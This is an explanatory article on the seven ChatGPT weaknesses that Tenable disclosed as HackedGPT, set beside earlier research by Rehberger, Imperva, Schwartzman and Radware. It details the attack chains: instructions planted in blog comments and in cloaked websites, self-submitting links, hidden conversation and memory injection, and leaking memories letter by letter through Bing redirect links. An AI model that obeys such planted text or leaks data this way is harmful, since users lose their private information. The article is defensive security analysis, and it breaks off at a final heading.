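# HackedGPT: the seven ChatGPT flaws that Tenable disclosed in November 2025

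## What did Tenable disclose, and which parts of ChatGPT were involved?

The American cybersecurity company Tenable gave the name HackedGPT to seven weaknesses in ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational assistant. Moshe Bernstein and Liv Matan published them on 5 November 2025 in Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), a technical report that includes research by Yarden Curiel. The weaknesses were most harmful when chained together, because an attacker could then use text on a web page to take control of ChatGPT's answers, write an instruction into the notes that ChatGPT keeps about its user, and extract private details from those notes.

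The seven findings, with Tenable's headings shortened, are:

1. Indirect prompt injection through trusted sites
2. Zero-click indirect prompt injection through search
3. One-click prompt injection
4. Bypass of a safety mechanism
5. Conversation injection
6. Hiding of malicious content
7. Memory injection

Tenable labels the first four findings "vulnerability" and the last three "technique" in its headings. It defines neither term, and the distinction is unclear because the sixth finding, a "technique", relies on what Tenable itself describes as a bug in the ChatGPT website.

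Tenable did most of its testing on GPT-4o. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the report came out, and the researchers confirmed that "several" of their demonstrations and flaws still worked there. In the report's opening summary, Tenable says that the vulnerabilities affect GPT-5 without that qualification, but its screenshots fit the narrower wording. They show three of the four complete attacks running on GPT-5, and the memory attack only on GPT-4o.

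Tenable first wrote to OpenAI about one of the flaws on 10 December 2024. By November 2025 it had already made parts of the material public in advisories, which are formal notices of single vulnerabilities. Two of these are Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), from March, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), from July.

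### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the user wants summarised as a single stream of text, which it continues one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software in which a developer instructs a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. He compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised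 queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is a command, so that the database never runs the rest. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have a similar solution, because a language model does not separate commands from data and only predicts the next token.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a formal version of this point. A model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for trusted instructions and untrusted material. The word "write" in OpenAI's instructions and the word "write" in a blog comment become the same vector, with nothing attached to record where either came from. Suppose a detector then tries to work out from the model's internal representations whether a piece of text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted pieces are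 equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still errs 5% of the time, and the error disappears only at exactly 1.

The overlap follows from the shared vocabulary for single tokens, but Pant and colleagues only assume it for a model's deeper layers, where the representation of a word also reflects its surroundings. The theorem shows that perfect prevention cannot be guaranteed. It gives no error rate for any actual model, and a good defence could still stop most attacks. It also does not apply to designs in which a separate program, outside the model, decides whether to use a tool or write to memory. This matters for ChatGPT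 because one of its defences, a link check, ran outside the model.

Chat models receive text with labels that mark its role: the developer's system instructions, the user's words, the model's own output, or material from a tool such as a web browser. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. When they relabelled user text from 200 real conversations as tool output, the classifiers still rated it as user text with an average probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, so how the text sounded outweighed its label. In a further 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as the user's voice and 70% of the time when it registered most.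 They probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. GPT-4o was not among them, so the finding applies to ChatGPT only to the extent that OpenAI's larger models work the same way.

In *direct* prompt injection, the hostile instruction is in the user's own message, often because the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its rules. In *indirect* prompt injection, the instruction is in outside material, such as a web page, that the model reads for the user, who is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* covers only the indirect kind. It describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. Tenable's one-click finding falls between direct and indirect injection, because an outsider writes the text but a link delivers it as if the user had typed it.

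### ChatGPT as Tenable reconstructed it

Tenable studied ChatGPT from the outside. Its description of the system combines text that researchers had extracted from the model, experiments with web pages, and guesses, most of which Tenable labels as guesses.

Tenable learned of two ChatGPT tools from an extracted copy of the system prompt, the instructions from OpenAI that the model receives before a conversation begins. One, internally named *bio*, writes to ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts and preferences it keeps between conversations. The other is the web tool. Tenable also concluded that ChatGPT appends the stored memories to the system prompt. If that is right, the memories are part of the text the model works from whenever it writes a reply, so an attacker who controls the reply can reach them without a further break-in.

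OpenAI's documentation of memory covers only its settings and behaviour. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes saved memories, which it describes as details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep, from a separate setting that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats. In a later account, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember"; the ability to draw on other chats came in April 2025. Tenable described memory a little more loosely, saying that it was on by default and that ChatGPT could also save something that seemed important without being asked.

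Besides this long-term store, ChatGPT works from the current conversation. Each reply takes account of the earlier messages, including ChatGPT's own. This lets a user ask follow-up questions, and it also means that a sentence in one answer can influence the next.

The web tool had two commands, *search* and *open_url*. *Search* sent one or more queries, sometimes reworded, and returned a list of sites with short extracts. The user could request a search with a button, or the model could start one unprompted. ChatGPT answered from the extracts if they were sufficient, and otherwise could open some of the pages. Tenable believed that the index came partly from Bing and partly from OpenAI's own crawler, but did not know how the two divided the work. *Open_url* fetched a particular page. ChatGPT seemed to keep copies of pages it had opened, since it answered a second question about the same address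 without visiting it again.

Tenable's most important inference is that open_url had a separate, less capable model, SearchGPT, read those pages, and that this model had no access to the user's memories or conversation. ChatGPT then either passed on SearchGPT's text unchanged or reworked it to suit the question. As evidence, Tenable reports that the system gave its name as SearchGPT while browsing and as ChatGPT in ordinary conversation. Also, when the researchers used an account with a saved memory asking for emojis in every response, the text that came from browsing had none.

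The emoji test is good evidence that the memories did not reach whatever was reading the page. It is weaker evidence for a second model, because the same model would behave the same way under a different system prompt without the memories. A model's statement of its own name is also weak evidence, since a developer can set the name in the prompt. Tenable's March advisory uses "SearchGPT" for the whole search service, which queries Bing and summarises the results, while its November report uses it for the reader behind open_url. Whether the reader is a separate model matters little for the attacks. They depend on a reader that cannot access private data but whose output goes to ChatGPT, which can.

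### Two barriers between a web page and private data

OpenAI has since explained, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), that an attacker needs both a *source*, a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A hostile web page is a source, and a link that carries data to a stranger is a sink. An attacker with only the page can distort an answer but can't steal data.

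SearchGPT was isolated, so if only SearchGPT read a web page, an instruction planted there would affect a model that held no private information. Tenable is again inferring that this was OpenAI's purpose. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable's advisory on the memory attack, says the separation is "presumably intended" to reduce the risk from browsing.

The other barrier, url_safe, was at the sink, the point where data could leave ChatGPT. It was needed because a web address can contain values, usually after a question mark, as well as the name of a server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that whoever runs the server receives the entire address and commonly keeps it in a log. A planted instruction could make ChatGPT end its answer with a Markdown image, a line of formatted text that makes the user's browser fetch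 a picture from a given address, and write the user's home town into that address. The browser would request the picture as soon as the answer appeared, and the town would end up in the attacker's log whether or not the server sent back a picture. An ordinary hyperlink can carry the same data, but only if the user clicks on it, so attackers prefer images. Tenable calls image rendering "usually the best technique" for exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

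The image leak was known before Tenable's work. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace the Red, recalls in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported it to OpenAI in early 2023 and met with little interest. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness, and Microsoft restricted image loading that May. OpenAI introduced url_safe in December 2023 but did not make clear how it decided that an address was safe.

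According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), the url_safe check ran whenever an image address or link appeared in the chat. The ChatGPT website sent the address to OpenAI's servers, which returned a verdict, and ChatGPT left out any link that failed. Tenable's experiments suggested that the verdict depended on factors including the domain's reputation, the presence and reputation of a subdomain, any values attached to the address, and the conversation so far.

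Tenable understood url_safe as a guard against both malicious links and data theft. In its 2026 posts, OpenAI claims only that it protects against data theft. OpenAI describes a check called Safe Url for cases where information from the conversation would be sent to a third party, and says the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. The posts describe a later version, so they confirm the check's purpose but not the rules it applied when Tenable tested it.

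An attacker starting from a web page therefore had to get past both the isolation and url_safe to steal a user's memories. Conversation injection and memory injection got past the isolation by making SearchGPT write instructions that ChatGPT then followed. Bing tracking links, which redirect from a bing.com address to another site, got past url_safe. The one-click link avoided the isolation because it delivered the attacker's text straight to ChatGPT.

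### Tenable's interest in the subject

Tenable benefits commercially from alarm about ChatGPT because it sells security software, including protection against this kind of attack. It says it has about 44,000 customers. On 6 August 2025, three months before HackedGPT, Tenable (2025) announced AI Exposure, a service that helps companies control their employees' use of ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot. The announcement lists prompt injection among the threats the service addresses, and the product's documentation has a page, Tenable's *Memories*, on the feature that the report shows under attack.

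Tenable's own interest shows more in its publicity than in its technical report. KBI.Media's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking*, a reprint of Tenable's press release, calls all seven findings critical in its headline and presents indirect prompt injection as "a new class of AI attack". The technical report treats prompt injection as a well-known issue. David C dates the term to 2022, and Ye and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on the indirect kind. Tenable's contribution was a set of specific ways to carry out such an attack on ChatGPT.

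The technical report and the advisories are the primary evidence for those specifics. They describe the steps, show screenshots of attacks on sites the researchers built, and log the exchanges with OpenAI by date. Press coverage does not independently confirm them. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*, for instance, retells Tenable's account and reports no tests of its own. OpenAI's conduct provides somewhat better support. The log in the July advisory records that OpenAI rolled out a fix for the one-click flaw, asked for further details when Tenable found the problem persisted, and then changed the product again.

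## How could text on a web page take control of ChatGPT?

An attacker first had to get one of ChatGPT's models to read an instruction. Tenable did this with a comment on a blog, a website built to turn up in searches, and a link to ChatGPT itself. According to Tenable, the comment and the website reached only SearchGPT, the isolated reader that could not see the user's memories. In those two cases, the attacker still needed a way to pass the instruction from SearchGPT to ChatGPT.

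### Comments on a blog

People often ask ChatGPT to summarise articles, and the page that SearchGPT fetches may include comments by strangers as well as the article. Tenable's researchers set up their own blogs with dummy articles, left a comment containing instructions for SearchGPT and asked ChatGPT for a summary. SearchGPT followed the instructions.

Tenable concluded that attackers could "spray" such comments across popular blogs and news sites and compromise "countless" users. Its screenshots show that the attack worked at least once, but it gave no success rate and reported no test on a popular blog or news site. Moderators there might delete the comment, or the page might load its comments too late for SearchGPT to receive them.

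A success rate would have been useful, because the wording of an attack greatly affects how often it works. Ye and colleagues ran a comparable test on OpenAI models, in which an agent summarised a web page containing a hidden order to upload a private file. A fake user command worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except one, where it worked in 26%. When the researchers added text imitating the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70%.

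In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat: Data Exfiltration Exploit Explained* (2023), Rehberger attacked Microsoft's chatbot through a web page and concluded that a simple comment or advertisement was enough to steal other data on the same page. Tenable's advisory on the memory attack calls planting prompts in comment sections "a new technique", though it is much the same as what Rehberger described. Tenable discovered that ChatGPT's browsing had this weakness too, and found a route from the comment to the user's memories.

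Web pages could still influence ChatGPT's summaries after Tenable's disclosure. In research reported in May 2026, Permiso Security found that instructions appended to a page could put fake security alerts and live phishing links into ChatGPT's summary of it (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Websites built for search results

The comment attack works only if the user asks about a particular page. To remove that condition, Tenable's researchers made websites about obscure subjects and waited for search engines to index them. One site, llmninjas.com, contained humorous information about their team. When they asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas team, it used the site as a source.

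Tenable expected Bing to be much less likely to index a page that contained only an attacker's instructions, so its server sent the hostile page only to OpenAI's software. Everyone else, including Bing and human visitors, received an innocuous page. Tenable found that it could recognise OpenAI's crawler from its headers, the short lines of information that a program sends when it requests a web page. These include a "user agent" that names the program.

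After OpenAI's crawler had indexed the change, a simple question about the team triggered the attack. ChatGPT's answer contained a phrase that the researchers had planted to show that the attack had worked. Tenable calls the attack zero-click because the user only has to ask a question.

Tenable's account doesn't make clear whether the instruction came from a live visit to the site or from OpenAI's index. Tenable describes SearchGPT visiting the site and finding the instruction there, but also reports that the attack began to work once the crawler had indexed the new page. If the instruction came from the index, it may have reached ChatGPT directly in a search extract, without passing through the isolated reader.

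The choice of subject made the test very easy, because almost nobody else had a reason to write about "LLM Ninjas" and the site's address matched the question. The test shows that ChatGPT could follow an instruction on a page that its own search had selected. It doesn't show how often an attacker could get a page selected for a question about a popular phone or an election, where thousands of established pages compete. In its March advisory, Tenable proposes search engine optimisation, which means adjusting a site to raise its ranking, but it reports no attempt to outrank real competitors. Its warning that attackers could target people by "political and social trends" is therefore a guess. Subjects with few pages of their own, such as a small company or a rare error message, are more plausible targets.

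Tenable also calls this zero-click vulnerability "unprecedented", which is hard to defend because *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) had already described indirect prompt injection against applications built on language models. Vice reported one of the paper's examples, in which an altered Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein contained a prompt in zero-size type. A chatbot asked about Einstein could read the page and follow the prompt. The researchers demonstrated the attack on mock applications and then found that it also worked on real ones.

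The British newspaper the Guardian tested ChatGPT's search tool in December 2024. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper made a fake page of product reviews and asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there. When the page contained hidden text asking for a favourable verdict, ChatGPT gave one even though the page's ratings were negative. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* reports that hidden text could also sway the answer without containing any instruction. In that case ChatGPT was repeating bad information rather than obeying a command. The Star (2025) added that a security researcher had reportedly got ChatGPT to return malicious code from websites.

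The Guardian published its article on 24 December 2024, one day after Tenable first asked OpenAI for a contact about the search flaw and six days before Tenable sent its full report. Tenable acknowledges the article in its advisory. Tenable's work went further because ChatGPT found the hostile page while searching for an answer to an ordinary question, and because the site showed its instructions only to OpenAI.

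### A link that submitted its own prompt

OpenAI let people include a prompt in a link to ChatGPT, using a parameter called *q*. Tenable found that ChatGPT's website submitted this prompt as soon as the page loaded, so anyone who clicked an attacker's link sent the attacker's prompt to ChatGPT as their own.

The text bypassed SearchGPT and arrived as a user's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells models to honour users' requests unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with them. Even a model that distinguished perfectly between users and web pages would therefore have had little reason to refuse. The ChatGPT website had to stop the attack, and OpenAI eventually changed how prompts are submitted there.

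Tenable's example link made ChatGPT give the same one-word answer from then on and save that rule in its memory. An attacker could use a less conspicuous link that requests a summary of a hostile website, so the user would see an ordinary request while the harmful instructions stayed on the site. Other parameters in the link let the attacker choose the model and turn on web search.

### From SearchGPT to ChatGPT

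Tenable used conversation injection to carry an instruction from SearchGPT to ChatGPT. The technique works as follows:

1. The text on the web page makes SearchGPT end its answer with a further instruction.
2. ChatGPT displays the answer, which becomes part of the conversation.
3. The user sends another message.
4. ChatGPT processes the whole conversation to prepare its reply, including the planted instruction, and follows it.

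At the last step, the model doing the work has access to the user's memories. The attack depends on the third step, so the planted instruction can't take effect if the user reads one summary and then closes the conversation.

ChatGPT should have ignored the instruction under OpenAI's own rules. The version of the *Model Spec* dated nine days before Tenable's report gives "No Authority" to anything in the assistant's own messages or in tool output, though OpenAI admits there that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes training its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and to ignore malicious instructions in tool output. That ranking does not include the assistant's earlier messages. Text from a web page starts out as tool output, which this training covers, but once it is part of an answer, it looks like something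 ChatGPT wrote.

A model also has to rely on its earlier messages to be useful. If ChatGPT proposes a plan and the user replies "go ahead", ChatGPT must carry out that plan. Ye and colleagues say the label on assistant text means, in effect, that the model should trust the text and continue from it.

Text that sounds like a model's own reasoning can influence the model even when the argument is absurd. Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning to harmful requests and found that absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When they rephrased the fake reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These forgeries were labelled as user or tool text and only imitated the model's style. In conversation injection, the planted text is part of an answer that ChatGPT gave, so it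 also carries the model's own label. Ye and colleagues did not test that case, but their results suggest that it would be at least as easy to exploit.

The programmer Simon Willison had warned against this kind of connection between models two and a half years earlier. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a *privileged* model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a *quarantined* model, which reads untrusted material and has no tools. This resembles the division that Tenable found between ChatGPT and SearchGPT. But Willison added that the privileged model must never see free text from the quarantined one, because that text could contain another injection.

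In his design, an ordinary program stands between the two models. When the user asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it and the program stores it under a name such as $VAR2. The privileged model receives only the name and tells the program to display the stored summary. The user can read the summary, but an instruction inside it never reaches the model with the tools. The quarantined model may send a result directly to the privileged model only if the program can check it, as it can with a choice from a fixed list of categories.

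ChatGPT had the separate reader but did not meet this condition, because SearchGPT's output went into the conversation that ChatGPT read. Meeting the condition would have made ChatGPT less useful, since it could not easily have answered follow-up questions about a summary it was unable to read. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it was complicated and made for a worse product. In April 2025 he welcomed a later design, CaMeL from Google DeepMind, which fixes a flaw in his. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and checks at each step where the data may go.

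Tenable calls conversation injection "a novel technique", but researchers had already shown injections passing from model to model. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built prompts that copied themselves between cooperating models like a computer virus. In Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini: Planting Instructions For Delayed Automatic Tool Invocation*, Rehberger planted instructions in a conversation for Gemini to act on later, and in 2024 he got a similar method to work on ChatGPT a few times. Tenable's discovery was narrower and more practical. OpenAI had isolated the model that read web pages, but then passed that model's output to ChatGPT in a form that ChatGPT would obey.

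Later work indicates that developers can considerably reduce this risk but not remove it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports tests of 14 kinds of attack on a system of six cooperating agents. Four changes to the system's architecture cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

### Hiding the instruction

The drawback of conversation injection for the attacker was that the instruction to ChatGPT appeared on the user's screen at the end of the summary. Tenable found a bug in the ChatGPT website that could hide the instruction.

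ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, which uses a line of text to open a block of computer code. The first word on that line normally names the programming language. The website did not display the rest of the line, so an attacker could have SearchGPT put the instruction there. The user would see an ordinary answer with a code block in it, but ChatGPT worked from the underlying text and still read the whole line. The user could discover the instruction only by copying the answer and pasting it somewhere else.

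Attackers had long hidden prompts on their own pages, as in the zero-size text of the Einstein example. Radware's *ZombieAgent* lists similar methods for emails and documents, including white text on a white background and text in disclaimers that people rarely read. These methods hide the prompt in the source material, while the code-block bug hid it in ChatGPT's answer, where a careful user might otherwise have noticed it. Tenable describes the bug only on ChatGPT's website, so the phone and desktop apps may not have hidden the same text.

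### Saving the instruction in memory

An instruction planted by conversation injection stops working when the user starts a new conversation. But Tenable found that SearchGPT's output could also make ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. ChatGPT then received that instruction in every later conversation, along with the user's own preferences. In Tenable's demonstration, it made ChatGPT leak private information with every response. If Tenable is right that memories are attached to the system prompt, the attacker's text from a web page then appeared alongside OpenAI's own instructions.

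Rehberger had planted false memories in ChatGPT more than a year earlier. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, he describes three methods he tried in 2024. A Google document worked well, with ChatGPT saving each bullet point as a separate memory. An uploaded image worked too. Web browsing was harder, because ChatGPT at first read his page but would not use the memory tool. He got around this a few times by combining a request for a picture with one for a new memory on the page.

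He soon found more dependable prompts, which he reports let web pages add memories or delete all of them with close to 100% reliability. He describes them in a follow-up post, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*. Another page made ChatGPT draw a picture based on what it remembered about the user. He explained that the website's text, the user's messages and the memories were all in "the same trust boundary", with nothing separating them. Tenable, which reported its findings to OpenAI that December, describes a reader with no access to memories. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI had separated the reader from the memories in the meantime, but a web page could still write to memory.

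OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report on false memories as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. The following month he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which he later named SpAIware. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains how a web page planted a memory that made ChatGPT's macOS app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to his server. The app sent the data in the address of an invisible image and continued to do so in new conversations. This worked because the Mac app lacked the link check that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT's website. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, but Rehberger noted at the time that websites and documents could still plant memories.

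Before Tenable contacted OpenAI, it was therefore public knowledge that attackers could plant memories in ChatGPT and use them to leak data continuously. Tenable showed that attackers could still combine the two after OpenAI had isolated the browsing model, and that this worked on the ChatGPT website, where a bypass of url_safe let the data out.

When memory injection made ChatGPT save something, the words "Memory updated" appeared above the answer. The code-block bug did not hide this notice, which is visible in Tenable's screenshot. Rehberger advised users to click on it and check what ChatGPT had stored. He advised OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from using sensitive tools automatically once a conversation contained untrusted material, so that protection would not depend on users noticing the message.

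## How could private data get out through links, and was that route closed?

Once ChatGPT was following a planted instruction, the attacker still had to get the user's data past url_safe, OpenAI's check on links and images. Tenable found that the check accepted every address on bing.com, including those that redirected to other sites.

Bing's search results link to each page through a tracking link, a fixed bing.com address that redirects to the page. Anyone who can get a site into Bing's index therefore gets a bing.com address for it. Tenable had Bing index some test sites, copied their tracking links and made ChatGPT use them in place of the sites' real addresses. ChatGPT's url_safe check approved the links, and ChatGPT displayed both the hyperlinks and the images. Tenable's advisory describes Bing's links as "essentially an open redirect as a service". An open redirect is an address on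 a reputable site that forwards visitors to wherever an attacker chooses.

The bypass alone let an attacker put a link to a malicious website under one of ChatGPT's answers. Stealing data took more work because a Bing tracking link has a fixed address. An attacker can't add private data to it, so a request for the link shows only that somebody loaded that page.

### Spelling with fixed links

Tenable got around this by having Bing index a separate page for every letter of the alphabet. To send the word "Hello", ChatGPT displays the links for H, E, L, L and O in that order. The attacker's server logs the five requests, and the attacker reads the word from their sequence. Every address existed before the conversation began, and none contains anything about the user.

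The capacity of this method is easy to calculate. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If ChatGPT chooses among k addresses and makes n requests, which arrive in order, the attacker can learn at most

n × log₂ k

bits. A ten-digit phone number needs ten links, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and ten requests. Each request conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the total is about 33 bits, enough to pick out one number from ten billion. An attacker who prepares more pages needs fewer requests. With 1,000 pages, one for each group of three digits, the same phone number takes four.

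Those figures hold only if every request reaches the server, and in the right order. Rehberger points out in Embrace the Red that requests can arrive out of order, and that browsers keep copies of what they have already loaded. A browser might therefore never send the request for the second L in "Hello". If it skipped every repeated digit of a phone number and the remaining requests arrived in random order, the attacker would learn only which digits the number contains, which is less than 10 bits. Tenable does not explain how it dealt with either problem.

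The letter pages work because the choice of which fixed address to open reveals information, so a defence that only stops ChatGPT from writing private data into an address won't block them. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes six ways for a website to learn what an AI agent is working on from the agent's requests alone. In the simplest, the page offers four links on different topics, and the agent reveals which of four tasks it has by following the relevant one. In another, the page offers a single link in each round. A request counts as 1 and no request counts as 0, so two rounds are enough to tell the four tasks apart.

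Even the absence of a message can carry information, so no filter can reduce the leak to zero while the agent can still contact the outside world. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) therefore aims only to slow the leak enough that an attacker can't steal passwords or customer records at a useful rate.

### Tenable's four demonstrations

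Tenable combined its findings into four complete attacks, which it calls proofs of concept. Private data leaves ChatGPT automatically in only two of them.

| Demonstration | Findings combined | What the user must do | Does private data leave? | Model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Injection through a blog comment; url_safe bypass | Ask for a summary, then click a link | Only if the user gives it to the malicious site | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
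| Comment | Injection through a blog comment; conversation injection; hidden text; url_safe bypass | Ask for a summary, then send another message | Yes | GPT-5 |
| Search | Injection through a search result | Ask a question | No, but the attacker controls the answer | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Memory | Any of the injection routes; memory injection; url_safe bypass | Fall for one injection, then use ChatGPT normally | Yes, with every later message | GPT-4o |

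The phishing attack is the simplest use of the Bing links. SearchGPT reads the attacker's comment and adds a hyperlink to the end of its summary, so the attacker does not need to reach the model that holds the memories. Tenable expects people to click because they trust ChatGPT, but did not test this on users.

The comment attack combines more of the findings. Suppose ChatGPT has saved that a user lives in Leeds. The attacker has already had Bing index the letter pages and has left a comment on a blog. When the user asks ChatGPT to summarise the blog post, SearchGPT reads the comment along with the article. SearchGPT has no access to the saved location, so it can't leak it. Instead, it follows the comment and ends its summary with an instruction for ChatGPT, hidden in the opening line of a code block.

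ChatGPT follows the hidden instruction only when the user replies, perhaps with a question about the article. It has access to the memories, so it can spell out the town by adding Markdown images to its reply that point to the Bing tracking links for L, E, E, D and S. url_safe approves the links because they are on bing.com. The user's browser then tries to load the images without any click from the user. Bing redirects the requests to the attacker's pages, and the attacker reads the town from the log.

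The letter pages can leak only a few characters per reply, but the memory attack leaks data with every later reply, so the attacker can collect more over weeks of use.

The search demonstration is the weakest of the four as evidence of data theft, because Tenable's steps end when SearchGPT gives an answer the attacker dictated. An attacker could presumably add the later steps of the comment attack, but the user would then have to send a second message, and Tenable does not demonstrate this combination.

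### Earlier leaks past url_safe

The letter-by-letter method was almost two years old when Tenable published its report. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how Rehberger tried it in December 2023, on the day he first noticed url_safe. He gave each of the 36 letters and digits its own image address on his website. Nine of the addresses passed the check, and he used two to send himself the word "hi". He could not work out why the address for *a* passed but the one for *d* failed. He considered the method slow and easier to notice than an ordinary image leak, and suggested that OpenAI limit each response to a handful of images.

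The security company Imperva later worked out part of the rule while studying what an attacker could do after breaking into a ChatGPT account. One option was to change the user's custom instructions, the standing preferences that apply to every conversation. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* reports that url_safe approved an address if that exact address already appeared in text the user had supplied, including those instructions. An attacker who could edit them could therefore list one address per character there and have ChatGPT choose among them.

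Imperva also found that url_safe was more lenient with a few domains, accepting any subdomain of google.com and any address on openai.com. Imperva suggested that an open redirect on such a domain could bypass the check, and Tenable found one at Bing. The Bing links were especially useful for an attack from a web page because they passed the check even though the user had not typed them.

Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, showed that an attacker can extract personal data without spelling it out. At the time, ChatGPT would open an address only if it appeared in full in the user's prompt, and refused to fill in a blank with the user's age. Schwartzman hid an instruction in a long piece of code, of the kind people paste into ChatGPT for help. The instruction listed six addresses, one for each age bracket from "under 10" to "50 to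 60", and told ChatGPT to open the one that matched the user. A single request revealed the user's age to within about ten years, or at most 2.6 bits of information.

ChatGPT could guess the user's age from a remark about leaving school or retiring, even if the user had never stated it. Schwartzman added that an attacker with two chances could use the first to make ChatGPT save any hint of the user's age in its memory, and the second, a month later, to collect the answer. He reported the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, the platform that handles its bug reports, and was told that it did not apply.

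Rehberger meanwhile found a much wider leak. He was looking for a domain that url_safe trusted and where an outsider could read the log of incoming requests. GitHub, the code-sharing site, met only the first condition. He could use it to send new orders to a ChatGPT account whose memory he had altered, but he couldn't see what ChatGPT sent back. Microsoft's Azure storage service met both conditions, because anyone can rent space there at an address ending in windows.net and read its log. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* explains how he used this to get data out, a method he presented at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024.

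Tenable acknowledges in its advisory that this research is similar to its own, but says it learned of it only after reporting the Bing bypass to OpenAI. The Azure leak was the more powerful of the two because Rehberger could put any text into the address and send a whole passage in one request. He reported it in October 2024 and found it still open in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows a hostile document making ChatGPT send him the user's recent conversations. He named apache.org as another trusted domain whose logs he could read.

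Tenable therefore contributed a reliable set of fixed links. In Rehberger's 2023 test, a quarter of the characters got past url_safe, while Tenable's links always passed and gave an outsider a link for every letter of the alphabet.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI's next defence was to stop ChatGPT from building web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that this was a response to ShadowLeak, an earlier attack in which the security company Radware used a hostile email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent add private data to a link. After the change, ChatGPT would open an address only in the exact form it had received.

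Zvika Babo of Radware got past this rule with fixed links, in an attack that Radware named ZombieAgent. The attacker sends the victim an email containing a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. When the victim asks ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail inbox, ChatGPT reads the email, finds the private data specified in it, and opens the address for each character of that data in order.

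Babo also solved the problem of order by supplying a separate link for each character in each position, so that "a in position 0" and "a in position 1" were different links. The server could then rebuild the text whatever order the requests arrived in, and a repeated letter no longer meant a repeated link. This makes the list longer, since a block of ten characters takes 260 links for the letters and 100 for the digits.

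ZombieAgent was harder to notice than Tenable's attack. Tenable's attack relied on images in the user's browser. In Babo's main version of ZombieAgent, ChatGPT opened the addresses from OpenAI's servers, sending the data out before the user saw a reply.

OpenAI had also tried to keep such attacks out of ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, the feature that links it to services such as Gmail, and it would not open an attacker's address stored in a memory. Babo found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connector. He used a shared file to plant a memory telling ChatGPT to read a particular email whenever the user wrote something, and he put the links in that email.

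Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 and, three days later, an improved version that it says worked 100% of the time. According to Radware's log, Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, so the evidence is not limited to Radware's own tests. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the first report. Radware does not explain what the fix changed.

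### OpenAI's rule for public addresses

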